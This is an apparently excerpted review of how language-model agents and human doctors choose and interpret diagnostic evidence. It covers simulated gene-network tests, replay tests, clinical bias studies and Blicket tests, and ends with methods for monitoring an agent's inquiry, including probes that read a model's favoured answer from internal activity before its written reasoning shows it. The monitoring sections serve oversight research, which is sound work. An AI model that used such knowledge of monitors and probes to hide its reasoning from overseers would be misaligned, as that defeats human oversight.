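Researchers often can't tell from a software record what the agent would have learned from a step it didn't take. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated organisms. Each has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is permanently on, makes the traits abnormal. The agent can't see the network. It has 31 experiments, in which it can raise, lower or block genes and switch signals on, and after each one it sees the three traits. It must commit to a diagnosis before it can try a treatment. All the names are invented, so knowledge of real genes doesn't help.

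Seven models each investigated 60 organisms. On the 20 of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both treated every organism successfully, but Opus identified only 55% of the faults and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for the fault, so checking only the treatments would not have revealed either model's mistakes.

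Running more experiments was not associated with better diagnoses. When a model ran more experiments than its own median, it was right 26% of the time, compared with 29% when it ran fewer.

Because the organisms are simulated, the researchers could compute the readings that every possible fault would have produced in every experiment. They listed the faults that would give initial readings within 0.10 of the true fault's. They called an experiment discriminating if the true fault and one of these alternatives would give readings more than 0.10 apart. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the true fault.

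In the 43 organisms with at least one alternative that an experiment could rule out, 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% expected from random choice. The difference was consistent across organisms but small. Agents could not see the network, so a score near 100% would be unrealistic, but random choice is still an easy standard to beat.

Gogleva and colleagues compare this result to confirmation bias, but they didn't measure whether the experiments favoured the agent's current hypothesis. An agent with no hypothesis could get the same score. The score is therefore evidence that the agent chose its experiments poorly, but it doesn't show that a favoured hypothesis was the reason.

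In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before committing. It typically ran another 16 experiments after that, yet only 30% of these sessions ended in the right diagnosis. About a fifth of all experiments were discriminating, so 20 random ones would usually include at least one. A single result may also rule out only one of several alternatives. But ruling out alternatives wasn't the main difficulty, because the models did no better (31%) on the 14 organisms where only the true fault fitted the initial readings.

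### Three results against a favoured gene

One agent suspected a gene called G008. In its fifth, sixth and seventh experiments, it raised, lowered and blocked that gene. Each time, one of the traits came out closer to the value expected from the true fault than to that expected from a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then named G008 as the faulty gene. After committing to this diagnosis, it ran an experiment in which a fault in G008 should have given a reading of 0.79. The reading was 0.60, which refuted the diagnosis too late to affect the agent's answer, though its treatment still worked.

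The three early results favoured the true fault only weakly. In each case the two predictions were less than 0.10 apart, which was too close to settle the question by the study's own standard. The agent still gave these results too little weight. Four of the available experiments would have settled the question, but the agent ran none of them before it committed and only one afterwards.

### The replay tests

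To find out why agents don't use discriminating results, the researchers showed such results to all seven models in a series of tests, giving less help each time.

In the simplest test, each model was given two candidate faults, the reading each fault predicted, and the actual reading. Every model chose the right fault at least 97% of the time. The next test planted a hypothesis by telling the model which fault it currently favoured. When the result contradicted that fault, the models dropped it in 94% to 100% of cases. The planted hypothesis therefore did little harm when the comparison was this explicit.

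The models did much worse with results that could not separate the two faults. They recognized such results as uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise mostly picked whichever prediction was slightly closer. Klayman and Ha described the same mistake in human interviewers.

For the remaining tests, the researchers took the record of one real session for each of the 43 organisms and cut it off just before the diagnosis. Opus 4.6 produced 42 of the records and Sonnet 4.6 produced one. All seven models read all 43 records. In the first version, the model saw two candidate faults and what each predicts for every experiment in the record. The second version left out the predictions, and the third left out the candidates too, so the model had to name the fault on its own. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on the same organisms when it ran its own experiments.

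| Model | Two faults, with predictions | Two faults, no predictions | No candidates given | Own session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record when they knew what each fault predicted. Without the predictions, every model did much worse, and some were barely above the 50% they would get by guessing. They showed the same drop on records written by Qwen 3.5.

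Suppose blocking one gene lowers a trait to 0.6. To learn anything from this, the model has to predict what the trait would have been if a second gene were stuck high, and what it would have been if a third were stuck low. That takes some understanding of how the genes affect one another, which the model can get only from the other experiments. An agent that can't make these predictions will struggle to interpret its results and to choose experiments whose results would differ between its hypotheses.

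Qwen 3.5 doesn't fit this explanation well. It named the right fault unaided in 77% of the records but chose it from two candidates in only 53%, though choosing should have been easier. The paper doesn't explain this gap. Replies in these tests were limited to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for working out predictions, so models that can reason at length might do better. All seven models are also older than the current leading ones.

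### Testing the true cause in both directions

Agents made the right diagnosis 71% of the time when they both raised and lowered the faulty gene, 4% of the time when they changed it in only one direction, and never when they didn't change it. The order was the same for every model.

Testing both ways might help because comparing the two results gives more information about a gene than either result alone. If a gene is stuck at its highest level, for example, raising it further should change little, while blocking it could bring the traits back towards normal.

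But the agent may also have tested the gene both ways because it already suspected that gene. The agent that named G008 did this with a gene that was not at fault, which suggests that agents examine whatever they suspect. The rules of the task also explain part of the gap. Agents could switch signals on but not off, so a session in which the fault was a signal could never count as testing in both directions.

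The researchers also ran a simple program, without a language model, that both blocked and boosted every gene. It was given the general formula for how genes behave, but it diagnosed only 10% of the medium-difficulty organisms. Collecting both results is evidently not enough without a good way to interpret them. To find out whether having both results helps a language model, researchers could require agents to test randomly chosen genes both ways and see whether diagnoses improve when the faulty gene is among them.

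### Asking the wrong thing or misusing the answer

The replay tests give a rough estimate of how many failures in the gene networks came from poor experiments. Excluding Opus 4.6, which was mostly reading its own records, the other six models identified 22% of the faults in their own sessions and 50% from the shared records. Better experiments therefore seem to have removed a little over a third of their failures. Some of the gain could have come from reading a finished record instead of running an investigation, but Opus 4.6 scored 58% both ways. Ideal experiments might have removed more failures, since the shared records were not the best possible.

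The balance varied widely between models. Sonnet 4.6 gained only three points from the shared records, while Qwen 3.5 gained 51. GPT-4o, which gained 28, had averaged about seven experiments per session and touched only a quarter of the genes.

The microservice failures cannot be divided like this, because many runs went wrong in both ways. Given the shares in the table of codes, at least 40% of Sonnet's failed runs and 30% of Qwen's must have included both a test the agent never ran and evidence it misread. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen failed mainly through omissions and Sonnet mainly through misreading. Similarly, different models lost contrary evidence at different stages of a document search.

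Their attempted remedy is better evidence that poor questions cause some of the failures. On 400 incidents from another system, an agent using the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro found the right cause 43.5% of the time. When the researchers gave it a profile of the available data before its first query, its accuracy rose to 48.0%. Adding instructions to check its own work, at the start and before the final answer, raised accuracy to 52.5%. In further tests on six agent programs, the two measures together reduced the share of runs with an untested link between services from 57.3% to 44.7%. Misreadings of what the data meant for a service did not become less common (11.8% before and 13.6% after).

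## Comparison with how people look for information

Like models, people miss the right answer by asking poor questions and by misusing the replies. Doctors are the closest comparison, because their work resembles the simulated interviews and because in several experiments, researchers recorded the doctor's first diagnosis or suggested one, then tracked what the doctor asked.

### Early diagnoses and premature closure

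Classic studies by Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found that physicians think of one or a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this work and a common explanation, which is that only a few hypotheses fit into working memory, and these guide what physicians ask and how they interpret the answers.

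However, an early diagnosis doesn't have to direct the first questions. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality*, physicians always began with fairly standard questions that tended not to focus on any one diagnosis. Kidney specialists asked about the urine, for example, and pediatricians asked about the child's birth. The physicians said this routine gave consistent results and saved mental effort. A doctor's questions, like a model's, may therefore come from a stock list rather than from the diagnosis the doctor has in mind.

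*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* reviewed 100 cases of error and found that premature closure was the most common cause. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and problems with procedures, teamwork or communication contributed to 65%. The reviewers counted almost six contributing factors per case, but inadequate knowledge was seldom one of them. In the interviews with models, by contrast, weak medical knowledge is hard to rule out as a cause.

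The review has two limits as a guide to how doctors ask questions. Its authors knew that each diagnosis had been wrong, and hindsight can make a reasonable decision to stop look premature. They also studied only errors, so their figures can't show how often doctors stop early and are right.

### A wrong diagnosis planted in an emergency

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, ran an experiment on people much like the one Xiao and Yu ran on search agents. Each of 156 medical students assessed a mannequin simulating a heart attack, while a physician voiced the patient from a script. The patient told every student that he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness. In the first version, the doctor had called it an emergency. In the second, the doctor had suspected a heart attack, and in the third, a pulmonary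 embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The students had four minutes, or five if they heard the wrong diagnosis of embolism. The researchers then repeated the first and third versions with 44 physicians.

| | Students | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the patient reported none | 92% | 95% |
| Right diagnosis when the patient reported embolism | 27% | 65% |
| Final diagnosis of embolism when the patient reported it | 60% | 26% |

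The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the planted diagnosis very probably caused the drop in accuracy. The size of the drop among physicians is less certain. They stopped the physician part of the study early because the difference was already large, and stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect.

The wrong diagnosis had little effect on how many questions people asked. Students typically asked seven with or without it, and physicians asked ten or eleven. But it changed which tests the physicians chose. With the wrong diagnosis, 52% ordered a blood test for clots, compared with 17% without it. They also examined the patient's legs, where such clots often form, more often (35% compared with 5%). Both are reasonable positive tests of embolism.

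Students typically asked just one question specific to embolism, the diagnosis they had heard, so many of those who accepted it had hardly checked it. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to recognize the heart attack. Before the exercise, the students had listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack, but those who listed these two were no more likely to ask about them. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that language models also fail to turn what they know into questions.

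A student has good reason to trust a family doctor, so the experiment can't distinguish attachment to a hypothesis from deference to the person who suggested it. The search experiments in which a user suggests an answer have the same problem. A wrong suggestion changes which evidence both doctors and some models collect, and makes them less accurate. The sizes of these losses in accuracy aren't comparable, because a four-minute emergency is too different from a search through short documents.

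### The format affects how biased clinicians look

In Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), *Confirmation bias*, 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students read about a 65-year-old man who was often close to tears and had apparently taken an overdose of sleeping pills. The researchers had written the case so that the right diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease, but 97% of the psychiatrists first chose depression. They could then read up to 12 further pieces of information, each with a short summary showing which diagnosis it supported. Six summaries supported depression and six supported Alzheimer's disease, but the full texts strongly favoured Alzheimer's disease.

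Few participants searched in a one-sided way. The researchers called a search confirming if it included even one more item for the first diagnosis than against it, and only 13% of psychiatrists and 25% of students searched that way. On average, psychiatrists chose more items against their diagnosis (4.6) than for it (3.8).

| Psychiatrists' search | Number | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for the first diagnosis | 10 | 70% |
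| Balanced | 32 | 47% |
| Mostly against the first diagnosis | 33 | 27% |

Mendel and colleagues conclude that searching for confirming evidence leads to wrong diagnoses. Prior doubt could also explain the link, since psychiatrists who already doubt their first diagnosis may both read more about the alternative and be readier to change. About 24 of the 31 psychiatrists who ended up wrong had read at least as much against their first diagnosis as for it, so one-sided searching can't explain their errors. Some may have read too little, since participants who chose six or fewer items were less accurate. Others must have read the contrary evidence and kept their diagnosis anyway.

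Clinicians look much more one-sided when they write their own questions than when they choose from a list. Van der Heijden, Cefo and colleagues described a patient with signs of several disorders to 86 psychiatrists, psychologists and trainees (*On the use of positive test strategies when diagnosing mental disorders*, 2022). The participants named the likeliest diagnoses and wrote up to ten questions. On average, 5.7 of these would tend to confirm the leading diagnosis and 2.1 would tend to count against it. For a second patient, they chose up to 15 questions from a list of 100, with averages of 8.5 confirming and 5.5 disconfirming. The share of disconfirming questions rose from 23% to 40%, although the different patient may account for some of the increase.

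Experience made no clear difference to the questions clinicians wrote themselves. But when choosing from the list, supervisors picked fewer confirming questions than trainees (7.2 compared with 9.1). The less experienced psychiatrists in Mendel and colleagues' experiment also searched for confirming information more often.

A question that counts as confirming may still be a good one. For a suspected narcissistic personality disorder, the researchers' example was "Do you long for admiration?", a positive test where a "no" would count against the diagnosis. They had no right answer to score the diagnoses against, so their results show a strong preference for positive tests but can't show that it did any harm.

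Together, the two studies suggest that testing clinicians with a menu misses part of the problem. A clinician has to think of a rival diagnosis before writing a question that favours it, whereas Mendel and colleagues' menu supplied both the rival and the evidence for it. The same caution applies to models. GPT-5.6 chose from a menu in one of Kesmen and colleagues' experiments and wrote its own questions in others, so comparing it with doctors is fair only if both use the same format.

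### Neutral facts taken as support

Kourtidis and colleagues measured how much doctors asked and how they interpreted the answers. In one experiment, 248 family doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty out of ten. They could then request up to seven more facts, chosen for their low diagnostic value. After each fact, the doctors rated how strongly it supported their diagnosis.

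For each extra point of certainty, doctors made about 8% fewer requests for information and saw about half a point more support in what they received. The models in Gogleva and colleagues' replay tests made a comparable mistake, usually treating a result that couldn't separate two faults as evidence for one of them. This is one of the closer similarities between people and models, because the researchers in both studies had chosen evidence that should have changed little.

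Some of the doctors' ratings were correct, though. The facts included a normal heart tracing and no blood in the stool, which fit a harmless diagnosis slightly better than angina or bowel cancer. Doctors whose first diagnosis was serious saw less support in the facts and changed their minds more often. The researchers also measured the doctors' certainty but didn't alter it, so a patient who looked especially typical might have caused both the certainty and the short search.

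### Readers who choose a side

When people choose which articles to read, they also choose which evidence they see. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of studies in which people stated a view or made a decision and then chose what to read or hear about it. The typical experiment offers a list of titles, half on each side. In one early study, mothers who thought genes mattered more than upbringing to a child's development, or the reverse, overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that agreed with them.

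People moderately preferred information that agreed with their views, by 0.36 standard deviations. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this result, from 91 studies, into 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one, so people chose opposing information about a third of the time.

People's preference for information that supported their view was weaker when they weren't strongly committed to that view, when the issue didn't touch their values, when they were open-minded, or when they had just read something that supported them. It was also weaker when the available information was poor. It reversed when opposing information was useful for a current goal. Someone preparing for a debate, for example, has a reason to read the other side's arguments.

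Confidence also weakened the preference. This may not conflict with the results for family doctors, because the doctors' certainty was associated with how much information they asked for, while readers' confidence affected which side they chose. A person who feels sure may see no need to look further but still be quite willing to read an opposing view.

These results are a poor guide to what search agents do. A reader who picks an article about abortion that matches their views may not be trying to settle anything, whereas an agent looking for the author of a document has a definite question. The reader is also given a list of titles to choose from, while the two GPT-5.6 models in Xiao and Yu's experiment went wrong earlier, when they wrote their queries. The closest human parallel may lie outside the laboratory. According to a 1965 review that Hart and colleagues discuss, people mostly encounter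 information they agree with because most of the information around them is of that kind.

### People and models with the same machine

The most direct comparisons use the Blicket test, in which a person or model works out which objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. Under an OR rule any one blicket is enough, and under an AND rule all of them are needed. Adults tend to assume an OR rule, even after seeing evidence for AND. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in models such as GPT-4o. Across models and prompts, they identified the right objects less often under AND rules than under OR rules. A program that always took the step with the highest expected information gain solved both kinds of task every time, in about the same number of steps.

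The two rules are symmetric. A player can find out whether an object matters by placing it alone on the machine under an OR rule, or by placing every other object on the machine under an AND rule. The AND rule is harder mainly for a player who starts by testing objects one at a time.

To compare models with people, GX-Chen and colleagues repeated an experiment in which participants watch tests rather than choose them. Participants first see results that hint at either an OR rule or an AND rule, then ambiguous results with new objects. Most models favoured OR even when the first results pointed to AND. Adults had done the same in earlier research, whereas four-year-olds correctly inferred AND.

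When models chose their own tests, they generally stopped sooner under an OR rule than under an AND rule, whereas children had explored about equally under both. Like the models, adults who chose their own tests in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) stopped sooner under OR, running an average of 6.4 tests compared with 9.6 under AND.

That study gave people and six models the same task, with four objects and no fixed number of tests. To succeed, a player had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule. For each rule, 51 adults took part and each model played 24 games.

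| Player | OR rule solved | AND rule solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

AND was harder for every player, but the gap varied enormously. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and current models are more capable still. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the "top human" players under AND, but they had selected those players for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

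In the AND games they solved, GPT-5 used slightly fewer tests than adults, averaging 10.4 to their 11.2. Since all 51 adults averaged 9.6, those who failed must have averaged about six. Stopping early may explain many of the adults' failures, though some of them might have gone on running uninformative tests.

People and models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Under AND, 16% of adults got both the rule and the objects wrong, and another 16% got only the objects wrong. When models chose the wrong objects, they had usually misjudged just one, which was less common among people.

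### Whether choosing the tests helps

Samiei and colleagues also tested whether people learn more from tests they choose themselves. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of one person from the first group. People in a third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. The table gives the average scores under the AND rule.

| | Right objects | Right rule |
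|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw results of another person's | 12% | 57% |

The first two groups had identical evidence, so the evidence alone can't explain the difference. A person who chooses a test presumably has a hypothesis in mind and knows what each result would mean for it. An observer may be considering different hypotheses that the same test reveals little about. The third group's score for objects is close to chance. Those participants may have taken another person's result as the answer to their own proposal, which would have been worse than having no result.

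According to the paper, models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but its models always chose their own. GX-Chen and colleagues gave models records of tests that other players had run. Under the AND rule, all the models did better with the information-gain program's records than with GPT-4o's, so poor tests were causing some of their failures. Most still fell short of near-perfect accuracy with the better records, so they also misread good evidence. This experiment varied the quality of the tests, while the human experiment kept the tests the same and varied who chose them.

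The closest equivalent for a model comes from the gene-network study, where Opus 4.6 did no better in its own sessions than when it read records that were nearly all its own. This suggests that choosing the tests gave it no benefit, but the evidence comes from one model and 43 organisms. A proper comparison would give one model's tests, step by step, to a second copy that had no part in choosing them.

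### Likeness in judgement as well as search

If models resembled adults because they had absorbed human habits of causal reasoning, they should also resemble adults on tasks that don't involve choosing a test. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) asked people and four models to judge how likely one event was, given others. For example, someone who hears a burglar alarm and then learns that the wind set it off should think a burglary less likely. Psychologists call this "explaining away", and people do it less than they should. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct pattern, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not explain away.

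*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models and 11 tasks. Most of the models did not make the typical human errors and followed the stated rules more strictly than people did. People seemed to allow for unmentioned causes, which may be sensible in ordinary life. The resemblance between models and adults in the Blicket test therefore doesn't extend to causal reasoning in general.

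### Rival explanations

Researchers explain one-sided searching in people partly by motivation. Hart and colleagues propose that people want both to defend their views and to be right, and that the balance depends on the situation. This explanation has good experimental support, because many of the studies changed people's commitment or gave them a reason to want the other side's arguments. It explains less about the clinicians, who had just met a fictional patient and had little to defend.

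The closest test with models gave a different result. Xiao and Yu found no clear effect when they described a fruitless search as the agent's own work, though a label in a prompt may be too weak to create any commitment.

A second explanation for why people neglect alternatives is that holding several hypotheses in mind takes effort and memory is limited. If so, a list of alternatives should help. Kourtidis and colleagues showed family doctors 12 possible diagnoses before the doctors asked for more facts. The doctors requested 4.4 facts with the list and 4.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the list, they also rated the facts as slightly more supportive of their first idea. Most had found their own diagnosis on the list, which may have reassured them. Three earlier studies had found that such lists improved accuracy, so the evidence for this explanation is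 mixed.

A model can reread the whole conversation, so it doesn't have the same memory problem, but it might still consider too few hypotheses. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by having a model write a set of different hypotheses as short programs, then choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. As the starting set grew from 16 hypotheses to 96, the model explored more efficiently, and the gap between AND and OR rules disappeared. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the number of hypotheses probably mattered. People and models may therefore both consider too few possibilities, but for different reasons.

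The most obvious explanation for any likeness is that models imitate human text, but this remains untested. GX-Chen and colleagues call it speculation and suggest looking for a causal link between training text and the preference for OR. They also warn that similar behaviour doesn't imply the same internal mechanism. Exposure to human writing can't be the whole explanation, because all the models learned from a great deal of it and still differed widely in the Blicket test.

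Training that rewards prompt, confident answers could also discourage questions. In *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues compared models' questions with those people ask on Reddit and found that the models used a narrower range of types. The effects of the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant varied between models and between types of question. The study didn't examine whether the questions served a hypothesis, nor did it isolate the effect of rewarding quick answers. Kriz and colleagues showed that rewarding informative questions improves a model's questions, but that doesn't establish that a different reward made them poor in the first place.

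Pagadala and colleagues tested deference more directly in models by wording the user's and the assistant's guesses identically. One of their two models adopted the assistant's guess more often, so deference to the user can't be the whole explanation. Meyer and colleagues' trial allows a similar test with people. Some participants would hear "pulmonary embolism" from a family doctor and others from a worried neighbour.

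## Detecting biased inquiry

In most experiments so far, researchers either planted the model's hypothesis or knew the right answer. Someone monitoring an agent at work usually has neither advantage. To judge whether a question is biased, they would need to know which hypothesis the agent favours and whether it could have asked a more informative question. To attribute the question to that hypothesis, they would also need to know what the agent would have asked if it had favoured a different one.

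### Inferring the hypothesis from the questions

An observer who has only the transcript can work backwards from the questions to the guess. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) does something similar for characters in an animation, using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible goal whenever a character acts. For an examiner that favours either hypothesis $h_1$ or hypothesis $h_2$, the odds after $n$ questions are

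$$\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(q_t\mid h_1, r_t)}{P(q_t\mid h_2, r_t)}$$

where $q_t$ is a question and $r_t$ is everything said before it. The first fraction is the odds at the start. Each later fraction is how many times likelier the question is from an examiner that favours $h_1$.

Suppose an observer thinks an examiner is equally likely to favour tension headache or giant cell arteritis. The examiner then asks about stress, which is six times as likely if the examiner favours tension headache, so the odds become 6 to 1. Two more questions of the same strength, about screen time and hydration, raise the odds to 36 to 1 and then 216 to 1, leaving the observer 99.5% sure. The numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly a few weak clues can make an observer nearly certain.

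The calculation assumes that each question is six times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, regardless of what the examiner has already asked. But stress, screen time and hydration could be consecutive items on a standard headache checklist. An examiner that has started the list will continue it regardless of its working hypothesis, so the second and third questions are equally likely under both hypotheses. The odds then stay at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If every examiner starts with this list, the first question is uninformative too, and the odds stay even. Follow-up questions cause the same problem, because any examiner might ask about working hours after a patient mentions a stressful job.

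The observer also needs to know how likely each question is under each hypothesis. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) gets these probabilities from a language model and selects the hypothesis that best explains all the actions together. For an interview, an observer could put each diagnosis in the prompt, run it many times, and count the questions the model asks. Counting whole sequences would show how much of the pattern of questions comes from a checklist.

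A harder problem is that this kind of inference assumes the agent acts rationally. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that automates the inference, makes this assumption explicit. An examiner might ask about jaw pain because it suspects giant cell arteritis, or because it favours tension headache and wants to rule the arteritis out. The observer has to assume a testing strategy to tell these apart. An observer who assumes that examiners mostly run positive tests will infer that this one suspects arteritis, but can't then use that inference as evidence that it runs positive tests.

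### Finding the diseases nobody asked about

Chouayfati and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by matching standard codes for the symptoms in an examiner's questions to particular diseases. If $A$ is the set of symptoms the examiner asked about and $S_d$ is the set associated with disease $d$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap S_d|}{|A|}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap S_d|}{|S_d|}$$

Precision is the share of the symptoms the examiner asked about that belong to the disease, and recall is the share of the disease's symptoms that the examiner asked about. In the headache case, the second examiner's recall for giant cell arteritis is zero. An observer can notice that omission during the interview without knowing the true diagnosis or what the examiner suspects, but does need a list of the diseases worth considering.

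The researchers also suggest weighting symptoms by how often they occur in the disease, from 1.0 for those always present to 0.1 for very rare ones. Another measure, the reliability score, counts a correct diagnosis only if the examiner asked enough relevant questions, which excludes lucky guesses.

The researchers' main test for anchoring checks whether every symptom asked about belongs to one wrong diagnosis, so nobody can apply it until the true diagnosis is known. An appendix gives another measure, based on how far the questions stay within the symptoms of any one candidate diagnosis without exploring plausible alternatives. An observer could use this measure during an interview, but it gives a misleading result even in the researchers' own example. The successful examiner's questions all pointed to giant cell arteritis, so it looks at least as anchored as the examiner that failed.

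The symptom codes may also miss important questions. Stress, screen time and hydration are possible headache triggers rather than symptoms, so a table of symptoms might not connect them to migraine. An open question such as "Have you noticed anything else?" matches no disease, though it might prompt the patient to mention jaw pain. Chouayfati and colleagues provide 1.3 million synthetic cases, about 68,000 from real emergency visits and 415 from published reports. They tested no models, so they have no results showing how often these measures would flag a model or whether doctors would agree.

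### A judge that knows the right answer

Another approach is to have a language model read the questions. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze*, did this for agents that search the web. They gave OpenAI's o3 the agent's search queries and the correct answer, and asked it to judge whether more than half of the searches focused on the same wrong answer. Across four agent programs, o3 flagged between 6.7% and 9.7% of runs on 300 difficult questions.

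This method suits testing better than deployment because the judge must be given the right answer. It also counts only fixation on a wrong candidate, so it doesn't flag an agent that fixes on the right answer just as early and checks nothing else. The flagged runs will therefore fail more often than the rest even if fixation itself does no harm, so a link between these flags and failure would be weak evidence that fixation causes failure.

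### Comparing a question with its alternatives

To tell whether an agent's questions were poor, an observer has to compare them with other questions the agent could have asked. Knowing the agent's hypothesis, even perfectly, isn't enough. The lowest standard is choosing questions at random, which agents in the simulated gene networks barely beat.

A stricter standard is to compare each question with the most informative one available. In the earlier example with diagnoses A and B, question 1 would give the agent 0.21 bits less expected information than either of the others. The average shortfall over an interview would measure the quality of the agent's questions, and the observer could calculate it without knowing the true diagnosis.

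But as Jhaveri and colleagues point out, choosing tests by expected information gain requires an explicit set of hypotheses and a probability for each. The observer also needs the probability of every answer under every hypothesis. Researchers who build a simulator can compute all of these. In deployment, these values would have to come from past cases or another model's estimates. A list of hypotheses that left out giant cell arteritis would make the second examiner's questions look better than they were. As in the gene networks, a poor score also wouldn't show that a favoured hypothesis was the cause.

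### Running the same case again

An observer could also compare paired runs that differ only in the starting guess, as Xiao and Yu did. The observer can tell whether the questions changed without knowing the right answer. Showing that the change was harmful takes more information, such as which documents oppose each guess.

Xiao and Yu's search tool always returns the same results for the same query, so it can't cause differences between runs. The agent's behavior can still vary by chance, as GPT-5.4's did when it looked for software bugs. An observer therefore has to run each version several times and check whether the questions differ more between versions than within them.

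A company could run this test on agents that search documents or read code by replaying copies of real tasks in the background. A real patient can't start the interview over, and a simulated copy can only report what is in the record. Planting a guess also can't show that the agent's own guess steered the original run. A closer test would be to copy the conversation halfway through, add a different guess to each copy, and compare only the next question the agent asks in each.

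### Reading which answer a model favours

An observer with access to the model's internal activity might find the favoured answer before the questions reveal it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, while they were still reasoning about multiple-choice questions. The first used a probe trained on the model's internal activity, the second interrupted the reasoning and forced the model to answer, and the third had another model read the reasoning so far.

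On questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the reader could. On difficult science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the difficult ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

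If interviews work the same way, a model might favour a textbook diagnosis well before its written reasoning mentions it, while in a hard case the reasoning could be a fair guide to what the model favours. Forcing an answer in a copy of the conversation needs no access to the model's internal activity, but it may produce a guess that the model hadn't already formed. The probe chose among four options known in advance, whereas a patient's possible diagnoses aren't listed beforehand.

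A probe can also detect the word a model is about to write rather than a decision it has made. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied problems that a model solved after naming a wrong candidate in its reasoning. Just before it named the wrong candidate, they used one probe to identify the candidate it would name next and another to identify its final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, the first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, not much better than chance (18.6%). The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

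An observer who finds "migraine" in a model's activity may therefore have found only the next word of a question such as "Does anyone in your family have migraines?" However, in another test, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, Han and colleagues could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. That test also used different questions and a different kind of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

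*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a decoder model to answer open questions about another model's activity, without needing a fixed list of candidates. In one test, the other model had secret instructions to act as a famous person. Using only that model's activity while it read the user's message, the decoder identified the person 10.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did using both the message and the reply. The reply may not reveal the persona because Alan Turing and Claude Shannon might answer an everyday question in much the same way, just as two diagnoses can lead to the same question about a headache. But the persona came from an explicit instruction, and a guess that forms during an interview may be harder to detect.

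Even an accurate reading wouldn't show that the hypothesis guides the questions, which would take an intervention like the one on the preeclampsia prompt.

### A probe on the act of asking

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a probe to predict how often a model will reach the right answer to a maths problem after asking a question. The "student" model works on the problem, pauses, and writes a question for a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. The probe reads the student's internal state before and after it writes the question, and makes its prediction before the teacher replies.

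The researchers report the probe's accuracy as a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The probe's scores ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. These scores differ by model size and don't show an improvement from before the question to after it.

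These scores are less impressive than they look. If a model is right 85% of the time, always predicting 85% scores about 0.128. An appendix gives worse scores for the same models, from 0.195 to 0.209, and correlations of only 0.24 to 0.33 between the prediction and whether the answer was right. The probe evidently detects something, but it isn't reliable enough to judge a single run.

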